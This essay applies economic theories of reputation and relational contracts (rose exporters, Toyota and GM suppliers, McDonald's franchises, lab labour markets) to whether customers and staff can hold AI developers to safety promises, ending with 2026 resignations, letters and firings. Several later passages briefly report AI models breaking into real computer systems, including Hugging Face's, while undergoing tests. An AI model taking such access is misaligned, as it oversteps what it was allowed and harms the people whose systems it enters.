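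An AI accident is weaker evidence of carelessness than an exploding battery, because careful developers can have accidents too. When all the evidence is imperfect, even a company with an excellent reputation may invest less, because customers who are nearly certain of its quality blame failures on luck. In one numerical example from Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, where customers learn from a continuous stream of noisy reports, the company invests until customers are 90% sure of its quality and then stops. If customers get only imperfect bad news, and too little of it for its absence to reassure them, a company in the model may try harder after one failure but give up after repeated failures, which seems realistic.

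The incentive to invest also depends on how quickly quality becomes obsolete. If this happens very fast, the incentive disappears in the simplest good-news case but can survive in the simplest bad-news case. Quality probably becomes obsolete fairly quickly in frontier AI, because new models keep overtaking old safeguards. If so, fear of exposure will do more to keep a developer investing than hope of praise for a good test result or a published safety method.

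### Working to look careful

All these models treat safety work as one thing that the developer does or skips. In practice, the developer chooses among many kinds of safety work, and concern for its reputation can push it towards the wrong ones. Wolitzky (2024) calls this "bad reputation" in *Lecture 10*.

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) uses the example of a car mechanic. Each car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. Motorists see what the mechanic did to earlier cars but not what those cars needed. They also know that a few mechanics are crooks who replace every engine. An honest mechanic replaces about half the engines, but sooner or later several cars in a row will need a new one.

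Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2002), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, explain how this destroys the business. After some number of engine replacements in a row, motorists conclude that the mechanic is a crook and stop coming. One replacement before that point, an honest mechanic will do a tune-up even on a car that needs an engine, to avoid looking like a crook. Motorists foresee this, so they stop coming one replacement earlier. The mechanic is then tempted one replacement earlier too, and the same reasoning continues back to the first customer. A patient, honest mechanic earns almost nothing, even though without the crooks there would be an equilibrium in which everyone got honest repairs.

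Ely and colleagues find that two features matter most: customers can stay away, and anything the expert does that would attract them might also make the expert look bad. Safety testing can have both. Thorough testers find alarming behaviour, and customers who cannot tell whether the findings reflect a thorough test or a dangerous model may hold them against the company. After a series of alarming reports, a developer has a reason to run tests that find less. The result does not hold if customers initially think it likely enough that the company always tests honestly.

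Limiting customers' memory does not solve the problem. *Bad Reputation under Bounded and Fading Memory* (Sperisen, 2018) models motorists who see only a mechanic's recent work, and finds no length of memory at which reputation helps. The market still fails when memory is long, and when it is short, motorists never learn enough to change their decisions, so reputation neither harms nor helps.

Ely and Välimäki show that the losses can be avoided when everyone involved has long-run objectives. A customer such as a government department with a ten-year programme might fit that description better than a monthly subscriber. But Deb, Mitchell and Pai (2022), in *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting*, find that the relationship can fail even when both sides have long-run objectives. In their model, an expert is either good or bad, and only a good one can produce a success. Good ideas arrive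 only occasionally, so a good expert who needs to prove their ability also runs risky projects that, on average, cost the client more than they are worth. One of the paper's examples is a drug company scientist who recommends an expensive trial that will probably fail.

If failures are harmful enough, the client would rather not hire the expert, even when almost certain that the expert is good. Deb and colleagues find an odd remedy, in which both sides agree to end the relationship once the expert has succeeded. Experts then gain nothing by proving themselves, so they are willing to turn down the bad gambles. The researchers use this to defend term limits for politicians. An AI company's customers seem unlikely to agree to leave as soon as it has proved itself.

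Even when nobody doubts a developer's character, it may do only the safety work that outsiders can see. Suppose the 10 a developer spends on safety consists of 4 for visible work, such as published test results and safety papers, and 6 for hidden work, such as monitoring internal models. Only the hidden work prevents accidents, but the outside check covers only the visible work. Dropping the visible work saves 4 but, with a 10% chance of detection, costs about 16 in expected trust rent, while dropping the hidden work saves 6 and costs 3.3. The developer therefore keeps publishing and stops monitoring. It passes every check, but its chance of an accident is 3%, the same as if it had done no safety work.

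Making the check stricter would not help, because it would only give the developer more reason to do the visible work. The evaluator would have to check different things. Holmström similarly concluded that managers' concern for their careers can help or harm the firm, depending on how closely what makes them look good matches what makes the firm money. Visible work can be useful, since a published test can be a good test and other companies can learn from it, but the developer gains the same reputation whether or not the work is useful.

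### An accident that ends the company

The risk of being destroyed by an accident is, up to a point, reason enough for a company to be careful. Suppose the developer earns 100 a year, of which 20 depends on trust, and an accident would close it down. The chance of an accident is still 1% with the safety work and 3% without it, and there is no outside check. Skipping the work then costs the developer 16.5 in expected future profit, five times as much as when it could lose only the trust rent. That is more than the 10 it would save, so it does the work.

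But the company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose the safety work prevents a much rarer catastrophe, with a yearly chance of one in a thousand if the developer skips the work and none if it does it. The developer's future profits are worth 900 today, so its expected loss from skipping the work is 0.9 a year, and it would not spend 10 a year to avoid that. If the catastrophe would do 100,000 of damage to everyone else, the expected harm to them is 100 a year, and the spending is worthwhile. If the damage were ten times greater, that expected harm would rise to 1,000 a year, but the developer's own expected loss would still be only 0.9. Its owners and staff may care about the people who would be hurt, and might be hurt themselves. Those are good reasons to do the work, but they do not depend on whether customers would come back.

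## What do supplier and franchise relationships show?

The trust rent in these examples is invented, and economists can seldom observe a real one. Kenya's rose trade is an exception. Growers there sell either through public auctions in the Netherlands or directly to foreign buyers, mostly wholesalers, who want a steady supply. A grower that has promised roses to a buyer can always send them to auction instead, and the auction price shows how much it would gain by doing so.

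*The Value of Relationships* (Macchiavello and Morjaria, 2015) uses customs records of Kenya's rose exports from August 2004 to August 2008 and interviews with 74 growers. Courts play almost no part in the direct trade between growers and buyers. Roses wilt quickly, so a buyer can refuse to pay by claiming they arrived in bad condition, and the grower can reply that they were fine. Only 32 of the 74 growers had a written contract with their main buyer, and fewer than a third of those contracts covered volumes, quality and delivery dates. Most growers agree on one price with their main buyer for the whole year, but the auction price moves with the seasons and is very high just before Valentine's Day. Both sides therefore know in advance when the temptation to break a promise will be greatest.

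### What a grower gives up by keeping its word

Microeconomic Insights' *The value of international business relationships* gives an example. A grower sells roses to a florist for $10,000 in a week when the auction would have paid $25,000. Giving up $15,000 to keep its promise makes sense only if the grower expects future dealings with that florist to be worth at least that much. An economist can therefore apply the imaginary developer's condition in reverse, using the observed gain that the grower turned down to infer the minimum future rent.

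The buyer is also tempted to cheat, because once the roses arrive it could keep them and refuse to pay the $10,000. If neither side cheats, the relationship must be worth at least $25,000 to the two of them together, the amount the roses would have fetched at auction. For each relationship, Macchiavello and Morjaria found the week of each season when this auction value was highest. On average, a relationship was worth at least 3.8 times its usual weekly revenue, and the grower's part was worth at least 1.6 times that revenue. The average exporter's relationships were worth about $150,000 in total, according to Microeconomic Insights.

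These are minimum values, but the true ones are probably not much higher. If a relationship is already under as much temptation as it can bear, an unexpected rise in the auction price should lead the two sides to trade fewer roses in the peak week, keeping the amount at stake the same. Macchiavello and Morjaria found that a price 10% higher than expected was associated with about 9% fewer roses traded, which is close to the 10% the theory predicts, though the margin of error is wide. However, the customs records do not list the variety of rose. If some roses would have sold badly at auction, the growers who kept their promises gave up less than the figures suggest.

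The growers and buyers could cope with temptation by promising less in the weeks when promises were hardest to keep. An AI developer's customers lack this option, because the developer saves about the same amount by skipping its safety tests however much each customer buys. If customers responded to a greater temptation by buying less, they would reduce the developer's trust rent without reducing the temptation.

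Measuring a developer's trust rent in the same way would be very useful, but there are no auction prices to show what a developer would gain by breaking a safety promise. When OpenAI stopped some of its training in the summer of 2026, outsiders could not see what the company would have earned by carrying on. Even if they could, the pause would not show how much customers' trust was worth, because OpenAI also had to consider regulators, its own staff and the danger itself.

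### Why the oldest buyers were not the best served

In the theory described earlier, the best agreement can keep the same terms every year, so a relationship should not become more valuable just because it is older. But among the rose relationships, the minimum value of a relationship increased by about half when the number of past shipments doubled. Macchiavello and Morjaria found the same pattern when they followed the same relationships over time, so the explanation isn't only that the weak ones ended early.

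Their explanation is that buyers start out unsure whether a grower is reliable, and order more as they learn. Suppose a buyer thinks a new grower is equally likely to be one that never misses a delivery or one that misses one in 20. The average relationship had about 60 shipments in 20 weeks. After 60 deliveries without a miss, the buyer would be 96% sure the grower was the kind that never misses. The customer in the earlier AI example, who could learn only from accidents, learned far less in ten years.

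The relationships might also have grown because the two sides got better at working together. Ethnic violence after Kenya's disputed presidential election in December 2007 helped to separate the explanations. It broke out in some of the rose-growing regions and not in others, a few weeks before Valentine's Day, and none of the 74 growers had expected it. Growers in the affected regions reported that, on average, half of their workers were missing, and they could replace only about 5% of those.

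Macchiavello and Morjaria compared each grower's shipments to each buyer during the violence with its normal shipments to that buyer. In the affected regions, deliveries to direct buyers fell by about 16%, while sales to the auctions fell by about half. The auctions were paying more than most direct buyers at the time, so the growers gave up money to protect their relationships. Growers with direct buyers also seem to have tried harder to keep their workers, for instance by setting up camps for those who were threatened. Allowing for location and other differences, growers that sold only at auction lost 40 percentage points more of their workforce than growers that sold only to direct buyers, although this comparison covers just 42 firms.

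The growers could not supply everyone. Their reliability rose with the number of past shipments to a buyer, up to about 500, and then fell, so they did not simply favour their oldest customers. About a quarter of the relationships in the affected regions were past that point. Growers in the peaceful regions showed no such pattern.

A new relationship was not yet worth much, so a grower had little reason to make sacrifices for it. A relationship of middling age was valuable, and the buyer was still forming an opinion of the grower. After hundreds of good deliveries, a buyer would blame a missed one on the violence. The American Economic Association's *Tending to relationships can pay off for businesses too* (2017) adds that such a buyer would not want to start over with an unknown grower. Morjaria told the association that "these relationships take time, they are not just going to blossom."

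Of the 94 relationships in the affected regions, 16 did not last into the next season, compared with 8 of 95 elsewhere. In the affected regions, more reliable growers were more likely to keep their buyers. Buyers did not offer higher prices to get their roses through. Macchiavello and Morjaria suggest that such offers would not have been credible, because the temptation to break promises was already as strong as the relationships could withstand. This is some evidence against the idea that customers could promise an AI developer a bonus for good work in a crisis.

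The rise and fall in reliability is real-world evidence for the reputation models' prediction that a company can become so well trusted that it has less reason to try. This evidence applies to a crisis with an obvious outside cause, since the oldest relationships did not suffer in the peaceful regions. AI developers will often have a similar excuse. After an accident, a developer could blame a malicious user or behaviour that nobody had seen before, and customers could not easily tell whether more care would have prevented the accident.

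### Toyota, General Motors and the suppliers they shared

Some of what a car company wants from its suppliers is much harder to describe than a good rose delivery, such as a part that suits a car whose design is still changing. Helper and Henderson (2014), in *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors*, compared how GM and Toyota tried to get such things from their suppliers. GM's share of the American market fell from 46% in 1980 to 20% in 2009, the year it went bankrupt. Helper and Henderson point out that purchased parts made up 70% of GM's costs, while direct labour, which people often blame for the decline, made up only 10%.

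Until the early 1990s, American carmakers bought parts mainly on price. They wrote precise specifications, usually signed contracts for one year, and kept as many as six to eight suppliers for each part. Toyota and its Japanese competitors often gave a supplier only the outside dimensions of a part and the performance they wanted, and let the supplier design the rest. The supplier expected the business to continue as long as it did good work.

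The difference mattered most when plans changed, and the average part changed at least once during development. An American carmaker then had to amend the contract, and the supplier could charge a high price for agreeing, while a Japanese carmaker asked for the change and settled the cost later. AI safety needs this kind of flexibility because developers sometimes have to invent new tests partway through, as OpenAI did for its long-task model.

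Parts from Japanese suppliers had roughly a tenth of the defects of parts from American suppliers, but that could simply mean that Japan had better suppliers. Helper and Henderson cite a fairer comparison by Dyer and Hatch of American suppliers that sold to both Toyota and an American carmaker. Between 1990 and 1996, the average supplier cut its defects by 50% for Toyota, with which it had the better relationship, but by only 26% for its largest American customer. Some of the improvement probably came from Toyota's practical help rather than the prospect of more orders.

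Toyota collected more data on its suppliers than GM did, gave less business to those that missed its targets, and dropped those that failed to improve. It could do this because its engineers understood how the suppliers worked. To do the same, an AI developer's customer would need people who understood how the developer tests and contains its models, and the developer would have to give them access.

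GM's approach had long made sense because, while competition was weak, GM earned large profits and suppliers it could easily replace could not demand a share. Once Japanese competition had reduced those profits, GM had more to gain from cooperation and began to change. In a 1989 survey, its suppliers were more likely than Ford's or Chrysler's to expect help from their customer if a rival supplier made a better offer.

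Then in 1991 GM's North American business had operating losses of nearly $5 billion. GM's outside directors removed the chief executive in 1992, and the new management demanded that suppliers rebid all their contracts. By 1993 suppliers again felt they could not trust GM. It took GM until well into the 2000s to put a system like Toyota's in place across the company.

This history covers only two companies, so it can't show how much of GM's decline came from how it treated its suppliers. But the collapse of trust after 1991 is a clear case of a large company reneging when it was short of money. A safety promise could fail in the same way, even if the executives who made it were sincere, because different people may be in charge during the next crisis.

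### Believing a promise and understanding it

Helper and Henderson explain GM's difficulties with a distinction from Henderson's earlier work with the economist Robert Gibbons. An informal promise can fail because the other side does not believe it, which they call the problem of *credibility*, or because the two sides have different ideas of what it requires, which they call the problem of *clarity*.

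GM had trouble with credibility from the start. In 1982 its head of purchasing announced a new era of trust with suppliers, but in the same magazine article a purchasing agent admitted that efficient purchasing still seemed to mean having "a lot of vendors fighting over a job." Two years later GM wanted suppliers to move into its Buick City complex in Michigan. They were reluctant because moving was expensive and GM gave no assurance of future orders. They also dealt with local managers, whose incentives had not changed, and had no reason to think those managers would honour what head office had said.

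The problem of clarity was different. One GM vice president ordered a manager to photograph every square inch of a California factory that GM ran jointly with Toyota, and then make another GM plant look the same. The manager knew this was hopeless, because photographs could not show how the people there worked together. The promises between Toyota and its suppliers were just as hard to copy. Toyota promised to let a supplier make a "reasonable return", and the supplier promised to deal with problems quickly and well, but both sides had to learn from experience what counted as reasonable or quick. Gibbons recalls that another economist, Oliver Williamson, suggested thinking of relational contracts as "deals that start when you sign them."

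The imaginary developer's only problem was credibility, because everybody knew exactly what spending 10 on safety meant. A higher trust rent or a higher δ makes a promise more credible, but not clearer. Suppose a developer promises a hospital that it will test its model thoroughly, and spends heavily on testing whether the model would help someone build a weapon. The hospital thought the developer would test whether the model gives wrong doses. The developer has kept its promise as it understood it, but the hospital feels cheated and leaves.

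To the developer, this is the same as a false alarm from an outside check and weakens its reason to be careful just as much. A detailed public safety policy can therefore be worth having even if no court would enforce it, as long as customers and the developer interpret it the same way.

Many large companies deal with the clarity problem by grading their suppliers. *Forgiveness in Vertical Relationships* draws on 30 interviews at eight companies operating in the Netherlands. One company scored suppliers on quality, delivery, cost, responsiveness and innovation, and combined the scores into a green, yellow or red light. Suppliers could log in to see their scores. The company told them it expected green, but it dropped a supplier only for a red. Another company graded suppliers from A to D and dropped only those with a D. An outsider could not have verified most of these judgments, but suppliers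 knew how they were rated, and one bad month did not end the relationship.

In the same work's mathematical model, a buyer should be more forgiving when the relationship creates a lot of value and the alternatives are poor. But for a given total value, the buyer should be stricter when more of that value comes from things a formal contract cannot cover. An AI customer that depends heavily on one developer's model has reason to be forgiving, but it also has reason to be strict because its contract protects it from very few safety failures.

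### The profit that McDonald's left to its franchisees

Franchise chains set up a trust rent on purpose. A franchisee owns a restaurant, runs it under the chain's name and keeps much of the profit. This gives the franchisee a good reason to work hard, but not always enough reason to protect the chain's reputation. An owner who spends less on cleaning keeps the savings, while diners who fall ill may avoid every restaurant in the chain. If the chain has 100 restaurants and a food scare costs each of them $1,000, the careless owner bears $1,000 of a $100,000 loss.

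A chain can respond by making each restaurant too valuable for the franchisee to risk losing. *Costs of Control* (Kaufmann and Lafontaine, 1994) used financial data to estimate that becoming a McDonald's franchisee left a person $300,000 to $455,000 better off in 1982 dollars. This estimate counts all future profit at its value on the day they joined, minus everything they had to pay to join. Franchisees had even more to lose once they had paid.

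Kaufmann and Lafontaine argue that McDonald's restaurant owners are motivated by the profit they would lose if they lost the restaurant, as well as by their share of its earnings. McDonald's could in principle have charged new owners the full value of that profit when they joined, and they would still have been afraid of losing it. It charged less because few of them had enough money to pay that much in advance.

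The incentive to maintain standards could be strong. Suppose an owner could save $10,000 by neglecting the kitchen for a year. If losing the restaurant would cost the owner $300,000, the lower estimate, neglect would pay only if the chance of losing the restaurant for it was below about 3%. A chain that inspects its restaurants even occasionally should be able to keep the chance higher than that.

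McDonald's could choose how much rent an owner earned, inspect the kitchens and end the owner's franchise. Nobody has all three powers over an AI developer. A developer's trust rent depends on how much customers value safety and how good its rivals' products are, and either can change without anyone intending it. A developer that lost its customers' trust could also go on training and running its models, whereas a bad restaurant that McDonald's drops stops serving food under the McDonald's name.

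AI developers share something like a brand, since an accident at one company may make people lose confidence in the others. Microeconomic Insights describes a similar effect in developing countries, where misconduct by the first exporters can make it harder for later ones to find foreign buyers. But the AI industry has no head office that could expel a careless developer. The closest thing to a franchisee in AI is a company that builds its product on a developer's model, and there the developer acts as the franchisor and can cut the company off.

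### What diners could not see

Restaurant kitchens are a good test of reputation because diners eat out often but cannot see whether the kitchen is clean. In 1998 Los Angeles County began having restaurants display a hygiene grade card in the window. Inspectors already scored kitchens before then, so economists could compare hygiene before and after customers could easily check it.

Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that hygiene grade cards raised restaurants' inspection scores and that customers began to respond to changes in a restaurant's hygiene. They later studied how much reputation had achieved on its own. Before the cards, chain restaurants had better hygiene on average than independent ones, as the theory predicts, because a chain has more business to lose from one dirty kitchen. The incentive to keep a kitchen clean also depended on how much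 an area's restaurants relied on repeat customers.

Within a chain, however, franchised restaurants tended to score lower than company-owned ones. Cleaning should cost about the same in both, so Jin and Leslie concluded that franchisees were relying on the chain's good name without doing their share to maintain it. This difference disappeared after the cards arrived. Customers could then see a franchisee's poor grade in its window, so it could no longer rely on the chain's name.

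The study covered chains in general, so it does not show that the rents at McDonald's failed. It suggests that the usual mix of owner's profit, inspection by the chain and fear of losing the franchise did not fully prevent owners from being careless. More importantly, reputation alone had not raised hygiene to the level that restaurants reached once customers could see a grade. Restaurants have frequent customers and plenty of competition, so reputation ought to work fairly well there.

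Restaurants have the most reason to improve what inspectors mark, so a better score does not necessarily mean a cleaner kitchen. The imaginary developer likewise kept up its visible safety work and dropped the rest. The problem is probably less serious for restaurants, because inspectors have a good idea of what makes people ill and can see most of it when they visit. An AI evaluator has to look for failures that may never have happened before, and the company may choose what to show.

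### When the customer is another business

A business that buys AI shares some of the rose buyer's advantages. A software company that uses a developer's agents to write code, for example, sees their work many times a day and can tell when an agent deletes the wrong files or leaks a password. It has a strong reason to care because it suffers most of the damage itself, and it can switch to another developer's agents.

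Reputation could be very effective for safety work of this kind. Suppose neglecting that work caused faults that exposed the imaginary developer in half of all years, with everything else the same as in the accidents example. With a δ of 0.9, the developer would be willing to spend up to 83 a year to keep its customers, compared with 3.3 when customers learned only about accidents.

Customers cannot observe much of the other safety work by using the product. The software company cannot tell from the code a model writes whether the developer has protected the model from thieves. The OpenAI models that got into Hugging Face's systems were undergoing tests, so experience with OpenAI's products would not have warned a customer about them. Years of good service could even mislead customers if they took reliable code as proof that the company is careful about everything.

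Customers also differ in how easily they can switch developers. A company that has built products around one model may have to rewrite and retest them before it can switch, so its threat to leave is weak for a while. A company that moves to whichever model is cheapest this month can leave easily, but it treats developers much as GM once treated its suppliers. It pays nothing extra for trust, so a developer loses no trust rent when that company leaves.

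Even a business customer that could see everything a developer did would care mostly about harm to itself. A bank has good reason to pay more for a model that will not leak its clients' data. It has much less reason to pay for work that lowers the risk of an epidemic or an attack on the power grid, because it would bear only a small part of the damage and would get the same protection if another customer paid.

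## Can employees hold a developer to its promises?

A developer's employees see much of the safety work that its customers cannot. The people who test a model know how many days they had and whether anyone acted on what they found. They would find a broken promise as hard to prove in court as a customer would. But they can resign or speak out, and job candidates can turn down the developer's offers.

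Even a small chance that an employee will speak out can keep a developer doing safety work that customers can't see. In the earlier example, the developer kept up its visible safety work but dropped the hidden work, because this saved it 6 a year and lost it only 3.3 in expected trust rent. Suppose staff notice when the hidden work stops, and customers would leave if an employee told them. With a δ of 0.9, a 1.7% yearly chance of an employee exposing the developer is enough to make it keep doing the hidden work. But customers have to believe the employee, and an employee who wrongly accuses a careful developer does the same damage as a false alarm from an outside check.

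### A labour market with and without memory

Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004), in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, tested in the laboratory how much it matters that workers and firms can recognise each other. Students in Zurich played seven firms and ten workers in a market that ran for 15 rounds. A firm offered a wage and asked for a level of effort between 1 and 10. Each extra unit of effort was worth 10 to the firm and cost the worker between 1 and 3. The worker received the agreed wage however much effort they made.

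In one version, the experimenters enforced the effort the firm had asked for. In another, workers could choose any effort, and everyone kept the same identification number throughout, so a firm could go back to a worker who had done well. The third version was the same as the second except that the numbers changed every round, so nobody could recognise a past partner. Brown, Falk and Fehr (2011) reprint the results in *Competition and Relational Contracts*, alongside those of a follow-up experiment.

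| Version of the market | Average effort | Average wage | Trades between partners who dealt only once | Trades in relationships of six rounds or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effort enforced | 9.3 | 33 | 89% | 4% |
| Not enforced, partners traceable | 6.9 | 40 | 38% | 45% |
| Not enforced, partners untraceable | 3.3 | 24 | 92% | None |

Effort fell by 6 points when there was no enforcement and people could not recognise each other. Letting them recognise each other restored 3.6 of those points. Firms motivated workers by paying well and dropping those who disappointed them, which made a good job worth keeping. On average the two sides split the gains equally, whereas enforcement gave most of them to the firms.

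Everyone knew that the game would end after round 15, so by the reasoning about a firm's last year, workers should have made the minimum effort from the start. Instead, effort rose slowly for most of the game and dropped sharply near the end. Brown and colleagues attribute this to some workers who return fair treatment even when they have nothing to gain, and to selfish workers who imitate them as long as doing so brings in future business.

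The follow-up experiment had ten firms competing for seven workers, which is closer to the market for AI researchers. Average effort was almost the same, at 6.7, but the wage rose to 54 and the share of trades in long relationships fell to 23%. Workers accepted only 72% of their current firm's offers to stay, compared with 98% when jobs were scarce. Effort stayed about the same partly because workers responded to the higher wages by working harder.

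In these experiments firms discipline workers, but an AI researcher who wants to keep a developer honest is a worker trying to discipline a firm. The firms in Zurich could not break a promise about pay. Brown and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Wu and Roe in which firms could, and lasting relationships gave them a reason to pay what they had promised. That is encouraging, but workers always know whether they have been paid, while someone who tests models for biological risks may not know whether the security team got the money that management promised it.

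### Promises that employers broke

Employers sometimes break informal promises to staff. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (Halac, 2012) mentions that the investment banks First Boston and Goldman Sachs unexpectedly cut discretionary year-end bonuses, and that IBM abandoned an unwritten no-layoffs policy in the 1990s.

In Halac's explanation, staff cannot see how well the company could do without them. A company that badly needs its staff's goodwill will keep generous promises, but one with a good alternative would like to make the same promises, get the same hard work and then renege. The first company can't prove its sincerity by offering a better deal, because the second doesn't intend to honour the deal and so would be even keener to offer it. Under these conditions, staff learn which kind of company they work for only when it breaks a promise or one side turns down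 an offer, and trust may grow for years before that happens.

Recruits to an AI developer also can't tell from its safety policy whether it depends on safety-minded researchers or could easily replace them, because both kinds of developer can publish equally ambitious policies. When workers at Kodak grew anxious about restructuring and a possible takeover, the company replaced some of its informal assurances with a formal plan that guaranteed severance pay. A developer can't do the same for "adequate testing", because nobody can specify in writing what that means.

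Boards often pay executives bonuses that no contract fixes in advance. DeVaro, Kim and Vikander (2014), in *Pay-for-(Persistent)-Luck*, looked for signs that such bonuses are self-enforcing promises, which a company keeps only because it values the future relationship. If a court could enforce the bonus, their model predicts the same reward for success in good times and bad. If the promise is self-enforcing, the model predicts that a company that may not survive can credibly promise a large bonus only when business is good and likely to stay good.

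American data on chief executives' pay mostly fit the second prediction. Bonuses were larger after a year of rising sales, and the effect was almost ten times as large in heavily indebted companies as in those with very little debt. DeVaro and colleagues used debt as a sign that a company might not survive, which means a low δ. But one-off windfalls also raised bonuses, which neither version of their model predicts. Spare cash or the executives' own bargaining power may explain part of the pattern.

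This is discouraging for a board that wants to reward its chief executive for careful work that it cannot define. The bonus would be least credible when the company was in trouble, which is probably when cutting the safety budget would be most tempting.

### Recruits who explain why they said no

Dario Amodei thinks that competition for staff has already made AI developers more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), he writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few candidates have done this, he says, the other companies "almost without fail" become "much more interested in X". He sees similar effects among customers and in the media, and calls this process a "Race to the Top".

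The argument makes economic sense. Suppose a rival wants to hire 100 researchers, and each would accept 0.05 a year less to work for a company that does X. Adopting X would save the rival 5 a year in salaries, so it will adopt X if that costs less than 5. If X costs 10, it is cheaper to pay the researchers more. Recruitment should therefore spread cheap safety practices more effectively than expensive ones, unless researchers would give up a lot of pay for them.

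Recruits also have to know about X before they join. They can read a published safety policy or ask former colleagues, but they can't inspect how a developer monitors its internal models. They therefore reward the visible work that the imaginary developer was already willing to do. People who resign have seen the hidden work, so a rival's recruits, and everyone else, ought to learn much more from a well-explained resignation than from a well-explained acceptance of a job offer.

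Amodei is describing his own company's success, and he gives no example of X in that passage. A rival that becomes interested in a practice may not spend money on it. He acknowledges that the process works better for the leading company, but that being in the lead also speeds up the field. In a reply to a critic, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei goes further and calls the process "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier. A developer that accepts this has a safety argument for keeping up with its rivals, so its staff may find it hard to tell whether a decision to go faster breaks the promise or helps keep it.

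### What it costs to leave

In May 2024 Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned and said publicly that safety had come second to new products. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who led the team with him, left the same week, and OpenAI broke up the team. Vox then reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it dropped the terms.

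Terms like these are a serious obstacle to reputation. People leave jobs for many reasons, so outsiders learn very little from a silent resignation. If a developer can pay its critics to leave quietly, customers and recruits may learn nothing from the people who know most.

Ordinary pay can have a similar effect. AI developers pay staff partly in shares handed over across several years, and staff who leave early lose the shares they haven't yet received. A researcher who is still owed $4 million in shares gives up that amount by resigning. A rival may make up the loss if she joins it, but a researcher who thinks every leading developer is careless has no acceptable employer that would do so. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, was in roughly this position. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly"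 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

The shares she already owns also give her a reason to keep quiet. Suppose she has $5 million of them and her warning lowers the company's value by 2%. She loses $100,000. The real sums may be large. Nolan reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI at more than $1 trillion. After a listing, staff can sell their shares more easily, which should make it financially easier for the richest of them to leave.

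Worried employees also stay in their jobs for reasons other than money. Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but believe no rival would act as responsibly as they do. An employee who believes this will be reluctant to resign even after the company breaks a promise, because leaving would weaken the developer she trusts most. So threats to resign may be least credible when they come from the employees who care most about safety.

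Outsiders can't judge how worried Anthropic's staff are by counting resignations, because some worried employees stay. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed with his colleague Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the most senior employees are the most concerned. Both were still working at Anthropic when they wrote this, and it is to the company's credit that they felt able to.

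### Did the resignations and letters change anything?

Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that several safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic left publicly within about a week in February 2026. Early the same year, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter. It asked their companies to join Anthropic in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time to accept the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected.

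The largest letter was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies at one count and more than 1,300 at a later one. The statement had support from company leaders. Its signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories asked the American government to support international work on ways to slow AI development. They did not ask any employer to spend more on safety or stop development, because they thought a company would lose too much by slowing down alone. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, said he would also like developers to start designing such measures voluntarily.

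Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response to this growing concern among staff. That is the best evidence that staff pressure has made developers give anything up, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the break-ins. Both companies' models had just broken into real computer systems, which would have been a good reason to pause even if no employee had objected. It is also unclear how much Anthropic paused. It had said in August that it did not need to slow down, and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, describes both companies as pausing some evaluations. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

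Coxon's resignation got attention. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, Huamani reported, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) found in *AISN #81* that public interest in AI risk surged in the following days, partly because company chief executives were calling for a slowdown. On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators lasting access to OpenAI, similar to an employee's. The timing suggests that the publicity may have helped prompt this promise, though the break-ins had already put the company under pressure.

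None of this shows whether safety spending rose. Anthropic's 6% figure predates Coxon's departure, and OpenAI has published only the cost of its monitoring. Without comparable figures from before and after a wave of resignations, outsiders cannot tell whether the departures changed the budget.

Resignations may even have made safety work easier to cut. Suppose that the imaginary developer spends 6 a year on hidden safety work, that ten researchers would resign if it dropped that work, and that replacing each one costs 1. The developer pays 10 once and saves 6 every year, so it comes out ahead in the second year. The replacements took the job knowing what had happened, so they are less likely to resign over the next cut, and fewer people remain who would tell anyone about it.

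The threat is much stronger if later recruits remember the broken promise. MacLeod and Malcomson point out that one generation of workers can warn the next, and AI researchers are well placed to do this because they often move between companies and publish together. If the ten resignations made every future researcher demand 0.1 more a year, a developer with 100 researchers would lose 10 a year for as long as the memory lasted, so it would do better to keep its promise.

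### When the company dismisses the witness

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The researchers said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI disputed this and said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

Korbak, Wang and Balesni give their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Balesni had been working with other developers on a shared commitment to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. Both say they followed the company rules in force at the time, and that the rules for the breach investigation were still being written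 during it. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's sensitive email, through access she had already asked IT to remove, and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking a story to the press.

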